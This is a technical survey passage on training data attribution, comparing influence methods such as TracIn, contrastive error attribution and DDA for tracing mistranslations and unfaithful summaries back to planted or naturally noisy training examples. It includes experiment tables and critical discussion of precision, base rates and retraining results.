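For a translation model of around 100 million parameters, TracIn over several checkpoints is a sensible start. It needs no matrix inversion, was fairly stable in K and Søgaard's tests, and takes little compute if the search covers a limited pool. Scoring 10,000 candidate pairs at five checkpoints takes about 50,000 gradients, far fewer than one pass through three million pairs, though computing them one at a time is slower than ordinary training. Arnoldi iteration is better for searching a whole corpus for many different errors, because its preparation is done once and reused for every query. At this size, a training run takes a few hours, so it is also practical to average scores from two or three models trained with different seeds, and to check the scores by retraining without the suspect pairs.

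For a model with several billion parameters, the gradients are hard to store. One full gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so a million of them would take 14 petabytes. Compressed to 8,192 numbers each, they fit in about 16 gigabytes. If the error comes from fine-tuning data, the natural choice is to compute gradients only for the LoRA matrices, preferably in the early and middle attention layers, and to compare them with DataInf or with cosines of projected gradients. Fine-tuning again is usually practical, and the result on Llama-3.2 is a good reason to include a matched random control, which means retraining the model in the same way after removing the same number of randomly chosen examples.

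If the error comes from pretraining data, EK-FAC or LoGra can rank candidate documents that a faster search has already picked out. Hardly anyone can afford to retrain at that scale, so the ranking is only a list of documents for people to read and judge.

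## Tracing wrong translations to the training pairs behind them

Customers report many errors to companies that sell machine translation. Traditionally, an annotator studies the bad translation, guesses what the faulty training pairs look like, and writes a regular expression (a text-search pattern) to find them. Engineers then delete the matches and retrain the model. Lam and colleagues at Amazon tested whether influence scores could be used to find the faulty pairs instead.

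### From a complaint to a ranked list

The researchers trained a standard "base"-size Transformer for 100 epochs on German–English text from the European Parliament and news commentary. The August–January swap was one of four errors they planted. The others turned Oktober into December, Deutschland into Italy and Türkei into New Zealand, the kind of mistakes customers might report. Whenever a German sentence contained one of these words, the researchers put the wrong English word into its translation with a probability of 60%. About 40% of these pairs therefore stayed correct, which gave the model contradictory evidence.

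Suppose the model translates "Der Film läuft bei uns ab dem 25. August" as "The film will be filmed here on 25 January", and a customer complains that the month is wrong. Because that is the error under investigation, a person corrects only the month, giving "The film will be filmed here on 25 August". This is still a poor translation, because the German means that the film opens on that date.

For this error, the researchers searched a narrowed pool of 8,017 pairs. They computed each pair's gradient at five checkpoints, saved after epochs 5, 8, 15, 30 and 100. Most of these are early because the validation loss changes fastest then. They ranked the pairs by TracIn score averaged over the five checkpoints, using cosines instead of dot products to offset the effect of sentence length.

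### Building the query

The loss on a sentence is a sum over its words, and so is the gradient:

∇L(x, y) = Σₜ ∇ℓₜ, where ℓₜ = −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the German sentence and yₜ is the English word at position t. The model's sentence about the film has nine words, and only "January" relates to the complaint, so a query made from the whole output will also favor training pairs that resemble the other eight.

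One can instead use a good translation as the query, either the reference or the corrected output, and look for the planted pairs at the opposite end of the list, since they make a good translation less likely. This changes which pairs stand out but doesn't remove the irrelevant words.

Masking removes them directly by multiplying each word's term in the sum by one or zero. The coarse version keeps every word of the output that differs from the reference, so in the film example it would probably keep "will be filmed" as well as "January". The exact version keeps only the wrong word, or only the repaired word if the query is the corrected output.

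The last option is to subtract one gradient from another:

d = ∇L(x, wrong output) − ∇L(x, corrected output)

A contrastive query is the gradient of log p(corrected) − log p(wrong), the model's preference for the corrected translation over the wrong one. The model predicts each word from the German sentence and the English words before it, so the gradients for words before the error are the same in both translations and cancel exactly. Gradients for words after the error cancel only approximately. Training pairs that weaken the model's preference for the corrected translation get high scores.

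The table shows the precision in the top 1% of the ranking, averaged over the four errors. Lam and colleagues computed precision separately for gradients of the source embedding (the vectors that represent German words), the output layer (which scores candidate English words) and the full model.

| Query | Source embedding | Output layer | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 0.846 | 0.720 | 0.503 |
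| Reference | 0.876 | 0.794 | 0.481 |
| Corrected output | 0.930 | 0.905 | 0.531 |
| Wrong output, coarse mask | 0.893 | 0.840 | 0.654 |
| Wrong output, exact mask | 0.957 | 0.910 | 0.862 |
| Corrected output, exact mask | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.924 |
| Wrong output minus reference | 0.930 | 0.856 | 0.584 |
| Wrong output minus corrected output | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.987 |

Subtracting the corrected output nearly doubled the precision of the full-model scores. Subtracting the reference helped much less, because a reference usually differs from the model's output in many places and these differences stay in the query. A person can correct the output in a few seconds, and any method that uses an exact mask requires someone to locate the error anyway. The difference query's advantage grew further down the list. Among the top 10%, its precision was still 0.986 with the source embedding and 0.931 with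 the full model, while the precision of the plain wrong output fell to 0.765 and 0.442.

### Why the network component matters

To see what the different gradients measure, Lam and colleagues altered a test pair, "Noch kommt Volkswagen glimpflich durch" and its translation "Volkswagen gets off lightly", and compared the altered versions with the original.

| Altered version | Source embedding | Output layer |
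|---|---|---|
| Unrelated German, same English | 0.006 | 0.437 |
| Same German, unrelated English | −0.149 | −0.017 |
| Exclamation mark added to the English | 0.973 | 0.843 |
| Exclamation mark added to the German | 0.873 | 0.940 |

They repeated the random replacements with 3,003 other test sentences. When the German was random and the English stayed the same, the average absolute cosine was 0.004 for the source embedding and 0.428 for the output layer.

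The structure of the two layers accounts for this. Source-embedding scores, like those of TracIn-WE, depend only on the words that the two German sentences share. Two pairs with unrelated German sentences share little except punctuation, so their cosine is close to zero whatever the English says. In the output layer, the gradient at each position is

(p − e) hᵀ

where h is the network's internal state at that position, p is the list of predicted probabilities for all English words, and e has a one for the target word and zeros elsewhere. Its largest entries usually belong to the target word. Two pairs with the same English sentence therefore have large entries in the same places, and their internal states are also similar, because those depend partly on the English words so far.

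The gradient for a word depends on its context and on the target as well as on the word itself. Yeh and colleagues illustrated this with the word "not" in a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The product of the gradients for that word was 0.34 between two examples that used "not" in the same way and had the same label. It was −0.12 with an example that had the opposite label, and −0.05 with one that used "not only" instead of a real negation. By the same logic, the gradients for the German word "August" should point in different directions in a pair that translates it as January and in a pair that translates it correctly. This would explain the source embedding's good results on such swaps, even though it matches only on the German word and the pool also contains hundreds of pairs that translate August correctly.

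When the query was the plain wrong output about the film, the output layer's top three pairs were all correct translations of Januar, including one about a Cardiff report due in mid-January. These pairs probably do make "January" more likely, so their scores are not exactly wrong, but deleting them would remove good data and leave the August error in place. The source embedding's top result was also a correct pair, which was about an agreement expiring on 31 January and shared the words "läuft" and "ab" with the query, but its next two results were planted pairs.

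The difference query makes the output layer much more specific. At the position of the error, both outputs have the same preceding words, so p and h are also the same. The p terms cancel, leaving only the entries for "August" and "January".

The difference query helps only some components. The encoder, which processes the German sentence, rose from 0.485 with the plain wrong output to 0.985 with the difference query. The target embedding, which feeds the English words produced so far back into the network, never exceeded 0.474 with any query. This is probably because the vector for "January" in this layer affects only the words after it, so choosing the wrong month leaves no direct trace there.

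Many translation models save memory by using one set of vectors for the source embedding, target embedding and output layer. When Lam and colleagues trained such a model, the difference query reached a precision of only 0.891 with the shared vectors and 0.691 with the full model. The source embedding can't be chosen alone in these models, so their results are likely to be closer to these figures than to the perfect score in the table.

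### Precision against the base rate

The next table compares the four pools, with base rates calculated from Lam and colleagues' counts. The last two columns show the recall a perfect ranking would reach with only planted pairs in its top 1% or top 10%.

| Error | Pool | Planted pairs | Base rate | Best recall, top 1% | Best recall, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August → January | 8,017 | 925 | 11.5% | 9% | 87% |
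| Oktober → December | 11,927 | 2,422 | 20.3% | 5% | 49% |
| Deutschland → Italy | 15,360 | 4,891 | 31.8% | 3% | 31% |
| Türkei → New Zealand | 14,963 | 7,417 | 49.6% | 2% | 20% |

The average base rate is 28%, so the plain wrong output with the full model, which scored 0.503, was 1.8 times as precise as random picking. A perfect score is only 3.5 times the base rate. With the target embedding, the plain wrong output scored 0.334, barely better than chance. The top 1% contains only 80 to 154 pairs, so a precision of 1.000 means that every pair the method selected was planted, but these were only 2% to 9% of all the planted pairs.

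The results don't carry over to a search of the whole corpus. The 925 August pairs make up 0.03% of its three million pairs, and the top 1% would hold 30,000, so even a perfect ranking would have a precision of 3% at that cutoff. The researchers narrowed the pool with the words "August" and "January", which a company would also know from the complaint. But a regular expression could use the same words to find pairs with August in the German, January in the English and no Januar in the German. The experiment is therefore good evidence that influence scores can separate wrong pairs from very similar correct ones, but it gives no reason to prefer them to text search for an error as simple as a swapped month.

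### Copied sentences reverse the result

Lam and colleagues hoped to use influence scores to also find pairs that share an error but few words. They tested this on the model that had dropped from 29.99 to 17.64 BLEU after they added 176,004 copied sentences to its training data. As queries, they chose 40 test sentences that this model had repeated in German instead of translating. They searched a pool of 476,004 pairs, 37% of which were copies. The table gives the precision among the top 10%.

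| Query | Source embedding | Encoder | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 0.930 | 0.972 | 0.994 |
| Reference | 0.525 | 0.452 | 0.548 |
| Wrong output minus reference | 0.708 | 0.712 | 0.949 |

For the copies, the plain wrong output worked best, as did gradients from the full model. Both results were the opposite of those for the swaps. With the full model, the top 20% still had a precision of 0.986 and contained about 53% of all the copies.

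The reversal makes sense given how much of the output is wrong in each case. In the film sentence, only one word in nine was wrong, and the contrast helped by cancelling the other eight. In a copied sentence, every word is wrong, so the whole gradient carries the signal and nothing needs cancelling. Subtracting the reference only adds the gradient of an English sentence whose words have nothing to do with copying. The reference alone is an even worse query, because many kinds of pairs can make one specific English sentence less likely. As for the components, a month swap depends mainly on one German word, whereas copying the source is a general behaviour that Lam and colleagues suggest may be spread over the entire network.

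The pairs they retrieved shared little vocabulary with the queries. For a headline about a golfer called Langer, the source embedding's top result was the single word "Binnenmarktanzeiger" (internal market scoreboard), copied onto the English side. They conclude that influence scores can go beyond regular expressions. That holds for patterns that list particular words, but checking whether the two sides of each pair are identical would find every exact copy in seconds. Also, few other pairs in the pool probably had German on the English side, so the scores may have picked out German output in general rather than copying. Half-translated sentences would be a more informative test, because neither a word list nor an equality check would catch them.

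### When a contrast is worth having

A more recent experiment on language models also suggests that the value of a contrast depends on the error. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or word fragments), with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction. They checked whether influence scores identified those sentences. Their queries were pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and they subtracted the score for the wrong sentence from the score for the right one, which is nearly the same as subtracting gradients.

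The contrast was essential for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and for words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation. For sentences like "There are few cars", word order in questions, and facts, the correct sentence alone gave much the same ranking. Even with the contrast, precision among the top ten varied a lot. It reached 86% for the "there are" sentences but only 30% for reflexives. A keyword search with the same contrast found the reflexives perfectly. Many of the other sentences retrieved were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself".

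They compared three methods. The weakest was plain gradient similarity, which is close to what Lam and colleagues used, and the best for grammar was K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC. A curvature correction might therefore improve error tracing in translation as well. They also found that 22% of the top results for facts were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to cosine similarity, because scaling all gradients to the same length gives one matching word more weight in a short text. Several of the top pairs in the translation study were also short, among them "Italy is opposed to this" and "It was signed in January". A long training pair with the same error may rank lower simply because its other words reduce the error's weight.

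*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this dilution. Lam and colleagues masked the query, but the gradient of each training pair was still a sum over all its words. Yu and colleagues instead scored every token of each training document separately and kept only the ten highest scores. They tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, a language model they had fine-tuned on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function. In one setting, with 50 documents for each fact and an equal number of distracting documents that imitated the query, plain gradient products recovered 1% of the right documents, while keeping the top ten tokens recovered 30%.

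They also changed the loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to a target token, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p:

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log [p / (1 − p)])

A token that the model predicts with confidence therefore contributes almost nothing, even if it states the fact in question. Dropping the factor raised recall from 1% to 35%, and also keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 100%. Yu and colleagues then deleted the highest-ranked documents from an existing benchmark of real facts and retrained. At the largest deletion, accuracy for TRAK fell by 40% with the changed loss, compared with 8% without it. Keeping only the top tokens with that loss made a difference of at most six points.

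The factor 1 − p may matter for mistranslations too. In the planted swaps, the 40% of pairs that stayed correct should have kept the model from becoming fully confident about "January", so the wrong word kept a sizeable gradient. A real error that appears in every relevant pair could be harder to trace, because the model would learn it with near certainty and the gradient for the wrong word would shrink. The cosine doesn't solve this, since it rescales the whole pair and not its individual words. Nobody seems to have tested this on translation. Repetition also hurt some methods badly in Yu and colleagues' experiments. TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50. By comparison, the August swap has 925 pairs.

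### Where to cut the list

Lam and colleagues tried to choose the cut-off automatically but failed. A fixed cut-off doesn't work because the scale of the scores varies between queries, even for the same type of error. With the difference query and the source embedding, the highest score averaged 0.40 (standard deviation 0.10) over the nine August queries and 0.52 (standard deviation 0.19) over the eight October queries. A cut-off that suits one October query could miss most of the relevant pairs for another.

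They also tried cutting each list at the largest gap between neighbouring scores, which would remove between one and about three pairs on average. For Deutschland, with the difference query and the source embedding, this rule picked one pair for each of the 30 queries, although the pool contained 4,891 planted pairs. The score curves for sample queries fell steeply over the first few pairs and flattened out before rank 50, and they did not show where the planted pairs ran out.

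Taking a fixed percentage is no better. Taking the top 10% is close to ideal for the August pool, where 11.5% of pairs are noisy, but it misses at least 80% of the planted Türkei pairs. The right percentage depends on the share of noisy pairs, which nobody knows in practice. Lam and colleagues add that real training sets can contain billions of pairs and a much wider range of errors.

The scores are therefore better suited to diagnosis than to automatic deletion. An annotator who reads the first 20 or 30 pairs for the film complaint would soon notice that August is repeatedly translated as January, and could then write a regular expression to find the rest. A person still has to write the search pattern, but no longer has to guess what the faulty pairs look like. This approach works only for errors that a pattern can describe.

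### From retrieval to repair

Lam and colleagues measured retrieval but did not retrain the model on the filtered data, so they do not show that deleting the pairs would have fixed the translations. A rough calculation suggests that it often wouldn't. Since 60% of the pairs for each word were wrong, there were about 617 correct August pairs alongside the 925 altered ones. Deleting the top 10% of the pool under a perfect ranking would leave 123 wrong pairs, or 17% of the remaining August pairs, and the model would probably translate the word as "August" again. The same deletion for Türkei would leave "New Zealand" in 54% of the remaining pairs, and the model might well keep making the mistake.

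Better retrieval tends to go with better retrained models, but not reliably. Vitel and Chhabra measured the link on language-understanding tasks with deliberately added noise. When they averaged scores over layers in the usual way, the share of removed examples that were noisy had a correlation of 0.4 to 0.7 with accuracy after retraining, depending on the model and method.

### Real mistranslations and large language models

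No later study seems to use influence scores to trace real, reported mistranslations to natural noise, in either dedicated translation models or large language models. The nearest work covers parts of the problem.

Some research uses other methods to link noise with errors. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) showed that particular patterns of noise in the training corpus lead to particular kinds of hallucination (output unrelated to the source). When the researchers slightly altered training sentences, those the model had memorised were also far more likely to cause hallucinations. Most of these experiments used a small corpus because measuring memorisation took a lot of computation.

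*SALTED* (2022) did retrain models, after using detectors for specific kinds of error, such as mistranslated numbers and currencies, to filter a real English–German training set. Of the 48.2 million pairs, a standard filter kept 36.9 million and the detectors kept 41.7 million. The model trained on the detector-filtered data had a higher BLEU score than models trained on the unfiltered or standard-filtered data, and it made about as few errors of these specific kinds as the model with standard filtering. Errors in physical units hardly changed, however, which suggests that deleting the bad examples of a phenomenon may not be enough to teach a model the right behaviour.

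The closest study for large language models is *G-DIG* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which uses influence scores to choose good training pairs rather than find bad ones. Human translators revised 256 sentence pairs to serve as queries. The method started with 1.9 million Chinese–English and 256,000 German–English candidates and kept only those that lowered the loss on all 256 queries. It then grouped these pairs by their gradients and sampled from every group to keep the final set varied. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter models on the selected pairs and, as a control, on equal numbers of randomly chosen pairs.

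For both languages, they report that 1,000 selected pairs gave better models than 64,000 random ones. Three judges compared translations of 100 sentences per language. For Chinese, the judges preferred the model trained on selected data in 35% of cases and the one trained on random data in 12%. The figures for German were almost the same. Examples from the candidate pool suggest why random pairs did worse. In one, the English says that David Cameron called someone's behaviour racist, which the Chinese doesn't mention.

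Pan and colleagues also selected pairs with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. This takes less compute than the influence method, whose advantage over it was smaller. On COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, the influence method scored 78.3 for Chinese news, compared with 77.9 for the reward model and 75.6 for random selection. For German news, the influence method and the reward model tied at 83.3. The influence method had a clearer lead in BLEU, with 20.6 against 16.3 for Chinese.

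None of this traces a reported error. A query made from 256 good translations finds pairs that are helpful in general, and it could easily accept a pair whose only error is the month. The contrastive query from the August experiment would work the same way on a language model fine-tuned for translation, with gradients from the LoRA matrices, but the mistake might come from pretraining text that contains no sentence pairs.

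One retrained model that gets the month right is weak evidence that the deleted pairs caused the error, because even small changes to the data can have a large effect. *Improving Translation Quality by Selecting Better Data for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that training sets that differed by less than 3% still led to substantial differences in translation performance. Retraining several models and including a matched random control would make the evidence much stronger.

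## Tracing invented and wrong content in summaries and descriptions

Ladhak and colleagues did retrain their models after tracing errors. They studied summarizing news articles and describing restaurants from a list of facts, two tasks in which the output must be faithful to the input. Their method, contrastive error attribution (CEA), compares a wrong output with a corrected one, as the best translation queries did, but uses short bursts of training instead of gradient products.

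### Why it isn't enough to make the wrong output less likely

A simple way to trace an error is to look for the training examples that make the wrong output more probable. Deleting them should make that output less probable, but it won't necessarily make the correct output more probable. Suppose a model gives a probability of 40% to a summary that wrongly says China have reached the quarter-finals, 10% to the correct sentence, which says England instead, and the other 50% to thousands of different sentences. If deleting examples cuts the probability of the China summary to 15%, the freed 25 points might go to the England sentence, but they might equally go to one about Norway, or to a shorter sentence that still says China.

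In a problem with two classes, the freed probability has only one place to go. If p is the probability of the right class, the wrong class has probability 1 − p, and the gradients of the two losses are

∇(−log p) = −∇p / p

∇(−log(1 − p)) = ∇p / (1 − p)

These point in exactly opposite directions, so subtracting one from the other changes the length of the query but not its direction, and the ranking of the training examples stays the same. Researchers developed influence methods mostly on classification, where a contrast makes little or no difference. Ladhak and colleagues give this as the reason contrastive scores had received so little study.

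### From a handful of errors to a score

The user first collects 5 to 20 outputs that contain the same kind of error and corrects each one with as few edits as possible. For example, one generated summary began "Michael Mewshaw travel article on Naples, Italy", although the article never mentions Mewshaw. The corrected output begins "Travel article on Naples, Italy" and is otherwise identical.

The next step is to make two copies of a saved checkpoint and train each for three to five gradient steps, one on the corrected outputs and the other on the wrong ones. This gives two slightly different sets of parameters, θ⁺ and θ⁻. The score of a training example z is the difference between its losses under the two:

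S(z) = L(z; θ⁺) − L(z; θ⁻)

A high score means that the model's loss on z is higher after a push towards the corrections (θ⁺) than after a push towards the errors (θ⁻). Suppose a training summary wrongly mentions China, and its loss is 2.3 under θ⁺ and 1.9 under θ⁻. Its score is 2.3 − 1.9 = 0.4. A correct summary about England might have losses of 1.6 and 1.8, which gives a score of −0.2.

The score is closely related to the contrastive query for translations. After a single small step of size η from the same checkpoint, the two sets of parameters differ by

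θ⁺ − θ⁻ = η (∇L(wrong) − ∇L(corrected)) = η d

so S(z) ≈ η ∇L(z)·d, which is the gradient product of the training example with the contrastive query d. Over several steps the loss no longer changes in a straight line, and S(z) then measures the actual change where a gradient product would only extrapolate. CEA also pools all the collected errors into one query.

CEA also takes less compute, roughly two-thirds as much as gradient products at a single checkpoint. Calculating a loss takes one forward pass through the network, and CEA does this twice per training example, plus the few training steps. A gradient takes a forward and a backward pass, or about three times as much work as a loss. CEA stores just one number per example, while a full set of gradients would take far more space. For BART-base, the smaller of the two models in these experiments, with about 140 million parameters, the gradients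 for 204,000 training examples would fill more than 100 terabytes. But CEA needs another run through the whole training set for every new kind of error, whereas stored gradients would serve any number of queries.

Ladhak and colleagues found that the scores were very precise near the top of the ranking but became less reliable once they tried to find more than about half of the noisy examples. As a last step, they therefore labelled the 500 highest-scoring examples as noisy and the 500 lowest-scoring ones as clean, and fine-tuned Electra, a pretrained language model from 2020, to tell the two groups apart. They then used this classifier to rank the whole training set. An example can rank high in this new ranking simply by resembling the 500 labelled as noisy, so the ranking no longer estimates influence. This is useful if the errors follow a pattern, but if the examples labelled as noisy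 happen to share some harmless feature, such as a topic, the classifier may learn that feature instead.

### Planted swaps in news summaries

The first test used XSum, a set of about 204,000 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Wherever an article and its summary both named England, the researchers changed England to China in the summary with probability one half. They made three similar swaps with other places. They trained BART-base, a 2019 Transformer, for ten epochs and picked five wrong summaries per swap as queries. The corrected output for each query was the same summary with the original name restored.

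The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100. BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BARTScore compares the model's internal representations.

| Swap | Planted examples | Base rate | BM25 | BARTScore | TracIn | CEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England → China | 2,383 | 1.17% | 31.65 | 8.96 | 5.70 | 94.14 |
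| Wales → Scotland | 1,881 | 0.92% | 7.70 | 1.25 | 2.66 | 90.32 |
| Australia → France | 722 | 0.35% | 9.60 | 2.07 | 2.44 | 91.73 |
| London → Belfast | 1,234 | 0.60% | 2.70 | 3.39 | 2.05 | 96.40 |
| Mean | | | 12.91 | 3.91 | 3.21 | 93.15 |

A random ranking averaged 0.77, so TracIn was only about four times better than chance, and plain word matching beat it on every swap. CEA did far better than the other methods, but the comparison isn't quite equal, because CEA had the corrections as well as the wrong outputs, while the others had only the wrong outputs. To separate the effects, Ladhak and colleagues tested the method's components separately on the London–Belfast swap.

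| Variant | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| CEA | 96.40 |
| CEA without the classifier | 86.47 |
| CEA without the classifier or the contrast | 17.72 |
| TracIn with the contrast and the classifier | 86.83 |
| TracIn | 2.05 |

The contrast matters most. Removing the classifier lowered the score by 10 points, and removing the contrast as well lowered it by nearly 69 more. TracIn also reached 86.83 with the contrast and the classifier, so the training steps contribute much less. Anyone with working TracIn code could therefore get most of the benefit by changing the query and training a classifier on the results.

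The classifier helped more on the Wales–Scotland swap, where the scores alone reached 68.55 with five errors. Using ten errors raised this to 72.31, and using twenty did no better. The other settings made little difference. Increasing the gradient steps from 3 to 20 lowered the result by about two points, and a hundredfold increase in the learning rate lowered it by less than six. On the England–China swap, the scores alone reached 85.70 from an early checkpoint and 76.92 from the final one. By the final epoch the model has probably learned the planted examples so well that a small update hardly changes their loss. The small effect of bad settings is reassuring, because a user who doesn't know which examples are noisy can't tune them.

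However, as with the wrong months in translation, a text search for summaries that mention China when the article doesn't would find most of the planted examples.

### Unsupported names in New York Times summaries

The second test used natural noise. Ladhak and colleagues trained BART-large on summaries of New York Times articles and used spaCy, a text-processing library, to find names in its output. They counted a summary as wrong if it named a person and no word of that name appeared in the article. By this measure, 18.05% of the model's summaries were wrong. They corrected 20 of the wrong summaries to make the query. They then ranked the training set, deleted the top 20,000 or 50,000 examples, and fine-tuned BART-large again.

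Their examples show that many of these names are guesses at a missing byline. The newspaper's summaries often begin with the journalist's name, as in "Peter Marks reviews David Marshall Grant play Snakebit", but the article text in the dataset leaves out the byline. A model trained on such pairs learns to begin with a name and has to guess which one. It attributed the Snakebit review to Ben Brantley, another critic. It correctly guessed George Vecsey for a column about the baseball player Ken Griffey Jr., but the check counts both guesses as errors.

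True but unsupported details are common in other summaries as well. According to *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021), 30% of the named entities in BART's XSum summaries were absent from the article, and half of these were factually correct. Much of this knowledge seems to come from the XSum training examples. Deleting examples whose summaries go beyond the article can therefore remove correct background knowledge as well as the tendency to invent details. Whether that is a loss depends on what the summaries are for. The corrections in this experiment removed the journalists' names without replacing them with the right ones, so they steered the model towards summaries without bylines.

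The next table gives the results after retraining. ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference a summary reproduces, based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the rule-based row, the researchers deleted every training example that failed the same spaCy check.

| Method | Examples deleted | Summaries with unsupported names | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
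| None | 0 | 18.05% | 44.54 |
| Rule-based | 23,000 | 7.14% | 44.94 |
| BM25 | 20,000 | 16.04% | 44.22 |
| BM25 | 50,000 | 14.81% | 43.67 |
| BARTScore | 20,000 | 15.00% | 44.28 |
| BARTScore | 50,000 | 14.27% | 43.11 |
| TracIn | 20,000 | 17.16% | 43.16 |
| TracIn | 50,000 | 17.86% | 41.16 |
| CEA | 20,000 | 11.90% | 43.82 |
| CEA | 50,000 | 5.24% | 42.51 |

CEA reduced the error rate by about a third with 20,000 deletions and by 71% with 50,000. When each method deleted about 20,000 examples, the simple rule reduced errors considerably more than CEA did, and it didn't reduce ROUGE-L. CEA did better than the rule only when it deleted more than twice as many examples.

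Part of the reason is that spaCy misses some names. It did not recognise Joanne Starkey or Jon Pareles as people, so the rule kept the training summaries that begin "Joanne Starkey reviews" and "Jon Pareles reviews". CEA ranked both high. A model trained on the rule-cleaned data still credited the Snakebit review to a critic, this time Stephen Holden. The model trained on the CEA-cleaned data wrote "Review of David Marshall Grant's new play Snakebit" and named no critic.

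The results also miss any invented name that spaCy doesn't recognise. The researchers used spaCy to choose the queries, define the rule-based cleaning and score the retrained models, so the experiment measures only one narrow kind of error. A summary with a wrong date or place passes the check. A summary that gives somebody the wrong first name also passes if the surname is in the article. The fall from 18.05% to 5.24% therefore doesn't show how many summaries were accurate overall.

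The larger deletion also removed a lot of good data. A random ranking had an average precision of 17.75%, so about 18% of the training examples failed the name check. If these were the 23,000 that the rule deleted, the training set had about 130,000 examples, and deleting 50,000 removed more than a third of it. At least 27,000 of the deleted examples had passed the check, although a few of these contained names that spaCy had missed.

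ROUGE-L fell by two points after this deletion. Missing bylines might explain some of the fall, since a summary without the journalist's name overlaps less with a reference that has it. But ROUGE-L rose slightly after rule-based cleaning, which also led to far fewer names, so the loss of good examples is a more likely cause. Deleting the same number of examples with TracIn lowered ROUGE-L by 3.4 points and hardly changed the error rate. Ladhak and colleagues looked at sample summaries and saw no decline in quality after the 50,000 CEA deletions.

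The experiment had no matched random control, but the TracIn rows come close to one. TracIn's average precision at finding examples that failed the name check was 20.99%, not much above the 17.75% of a random ranking, and deleting its choices left the error rate nearly unchanged. BARTScore's average precision was 21.98%, but the error rate fell by three points after 20,000 deletions. The results don't include the variation between training runs, so differences of this size are hard to interpret, though the fall to 5.24% is much too large for that uncertainty to matter.

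CEA's own average precision was 44.72%, less than half of what it achieved on the planted swaps. This is probably too low, because CEA was marked wrong whenever it found a name that spaCy had missed. Opening with a byline is also an unusually regular fault, which a classifier can learn from 500 examples. Names that a model invents for many unrelated reasons would be harder to trace in this way.

### Wrong facts in restaurant descriptions

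The third test used the E2E restaurant descriptions. Ladhak and colleagues give two examples of errors by BART-base. The model put a coffee shop called Fitzbillies in the city centre instead of the riverside location given in the facts, and it left out that another coffee shop, Browns Cambridge, was family-friendly. Including omissions makes the test more useful because a name search can't find them.

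Earlier researchers had gone through hundreds of samples by hand and written rules to detect mismatches between the facts and the descriptions in this dataset. Ladhak and colleagues used these rules to find five wrong descriptions, corrected them, and ranked the training set. They then deleted as many examples as the rules would have corrected and retrained the model.

| Examples deleted by | Semantic error rate | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
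|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.08 | 53.42 | 33.81 |
| TracIn | 5.08 | 54.10 | 34.90 |
| CEA | 2.76 | 54.19 | 35.19 |
| Hand-written rules | 1.43 | 54.44 | 35.42 |

CEA cut the errors by 55%, TracIn by 16% and the rules by 76%. For a user without such rules, correcting five errors is far less work than analysing hundreds of samples, though someone still has to find those errors.

A random ranking scored 50.49 in average precision on this dataset, so about half of the training examples broke a rule, and each cleaned model was trained on only about half of the data. ROUGE-L and BLEU still rose in every case. Restaurant descriptions are short and repetitive, so a model can probably learn to write them from far fewer good examples than it needs for news summaries. This may be why deleting half the data did no harm here, while deleting a third or more of the newspaper data did.

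CEA and TracIn differed much less in retrieval than in their effect on errors, with average precisions of 71.60 and 65.79. Average precision counts every rule-breaking example equally, but some presumably do more damage than others. CEA may have been better at finding the more harmful ones, which is the purpose of error tracing.

### The same swaps in larger models

BART-large has about 400 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. All these experiments also used errors that were likely to come from the training data. The researchers had planted the cause in XSum themselves, and earlier work had linked noise in the other two datasets to the same kinds of error. Ladhak and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also go wrong by learning a misleading pattern from the data, and that it is unclear whether deleting examples would then help. Their method may be less useful for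 clean, curated datasets.

Larger models raise a further difficulty, because they already know a lot before fine-tuning starts. A 7-billion-parameter model has read about England, China and football long before it sees the first planted summary, and its gradients reflect that knowledge. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, tried to remove this effect. Their method is called debias and denoise attribution (DDA). Like TracIn, it averages gradient products over checkpoints, here one from each of N epochs, but it then subtracts the product for the base model, the version before fine-tuning:

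s(z, q) = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ(z, q) − β s₀(z, q)

Here sᵢ is the score at checkpoint i, s₀ is the score for the base model, and β sets how much of s₀ to subtract. Two texts about England matches have similar gradients even in the base model, so the subtraction is meant to leave only what fine-tuning added. Averaging over checkpoints reduces the effect of stopping training too early or too late. Like CEA, the method then takes the difference between scores for wrong and correct outputs.

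Wu and colleagues planted 1,000 examples of each of the four XSum swaps and fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models. The planted examples made up about 2% of the data, so the base rate for a single swap was about 0.5%. The table averages their results over the four swaps. Its first three columns show the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability (in per cent) that a randomly chosen noisy example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. The last column shows the precision among the top 500 examples, averaged over all three models.

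| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Precision in top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, renormalised | 57.4 | 58.4 | 56.6 | 20.2% |
| TRAK | 58.0 | 61.4 | 63.8 | 23.3% |
| CEA | 58.9 | 62.8 | 69.3 | 24.9% |
| BM25 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 44.3% |
| DDA | 91.6 | 89.9 | 87.2 | 68.2% |

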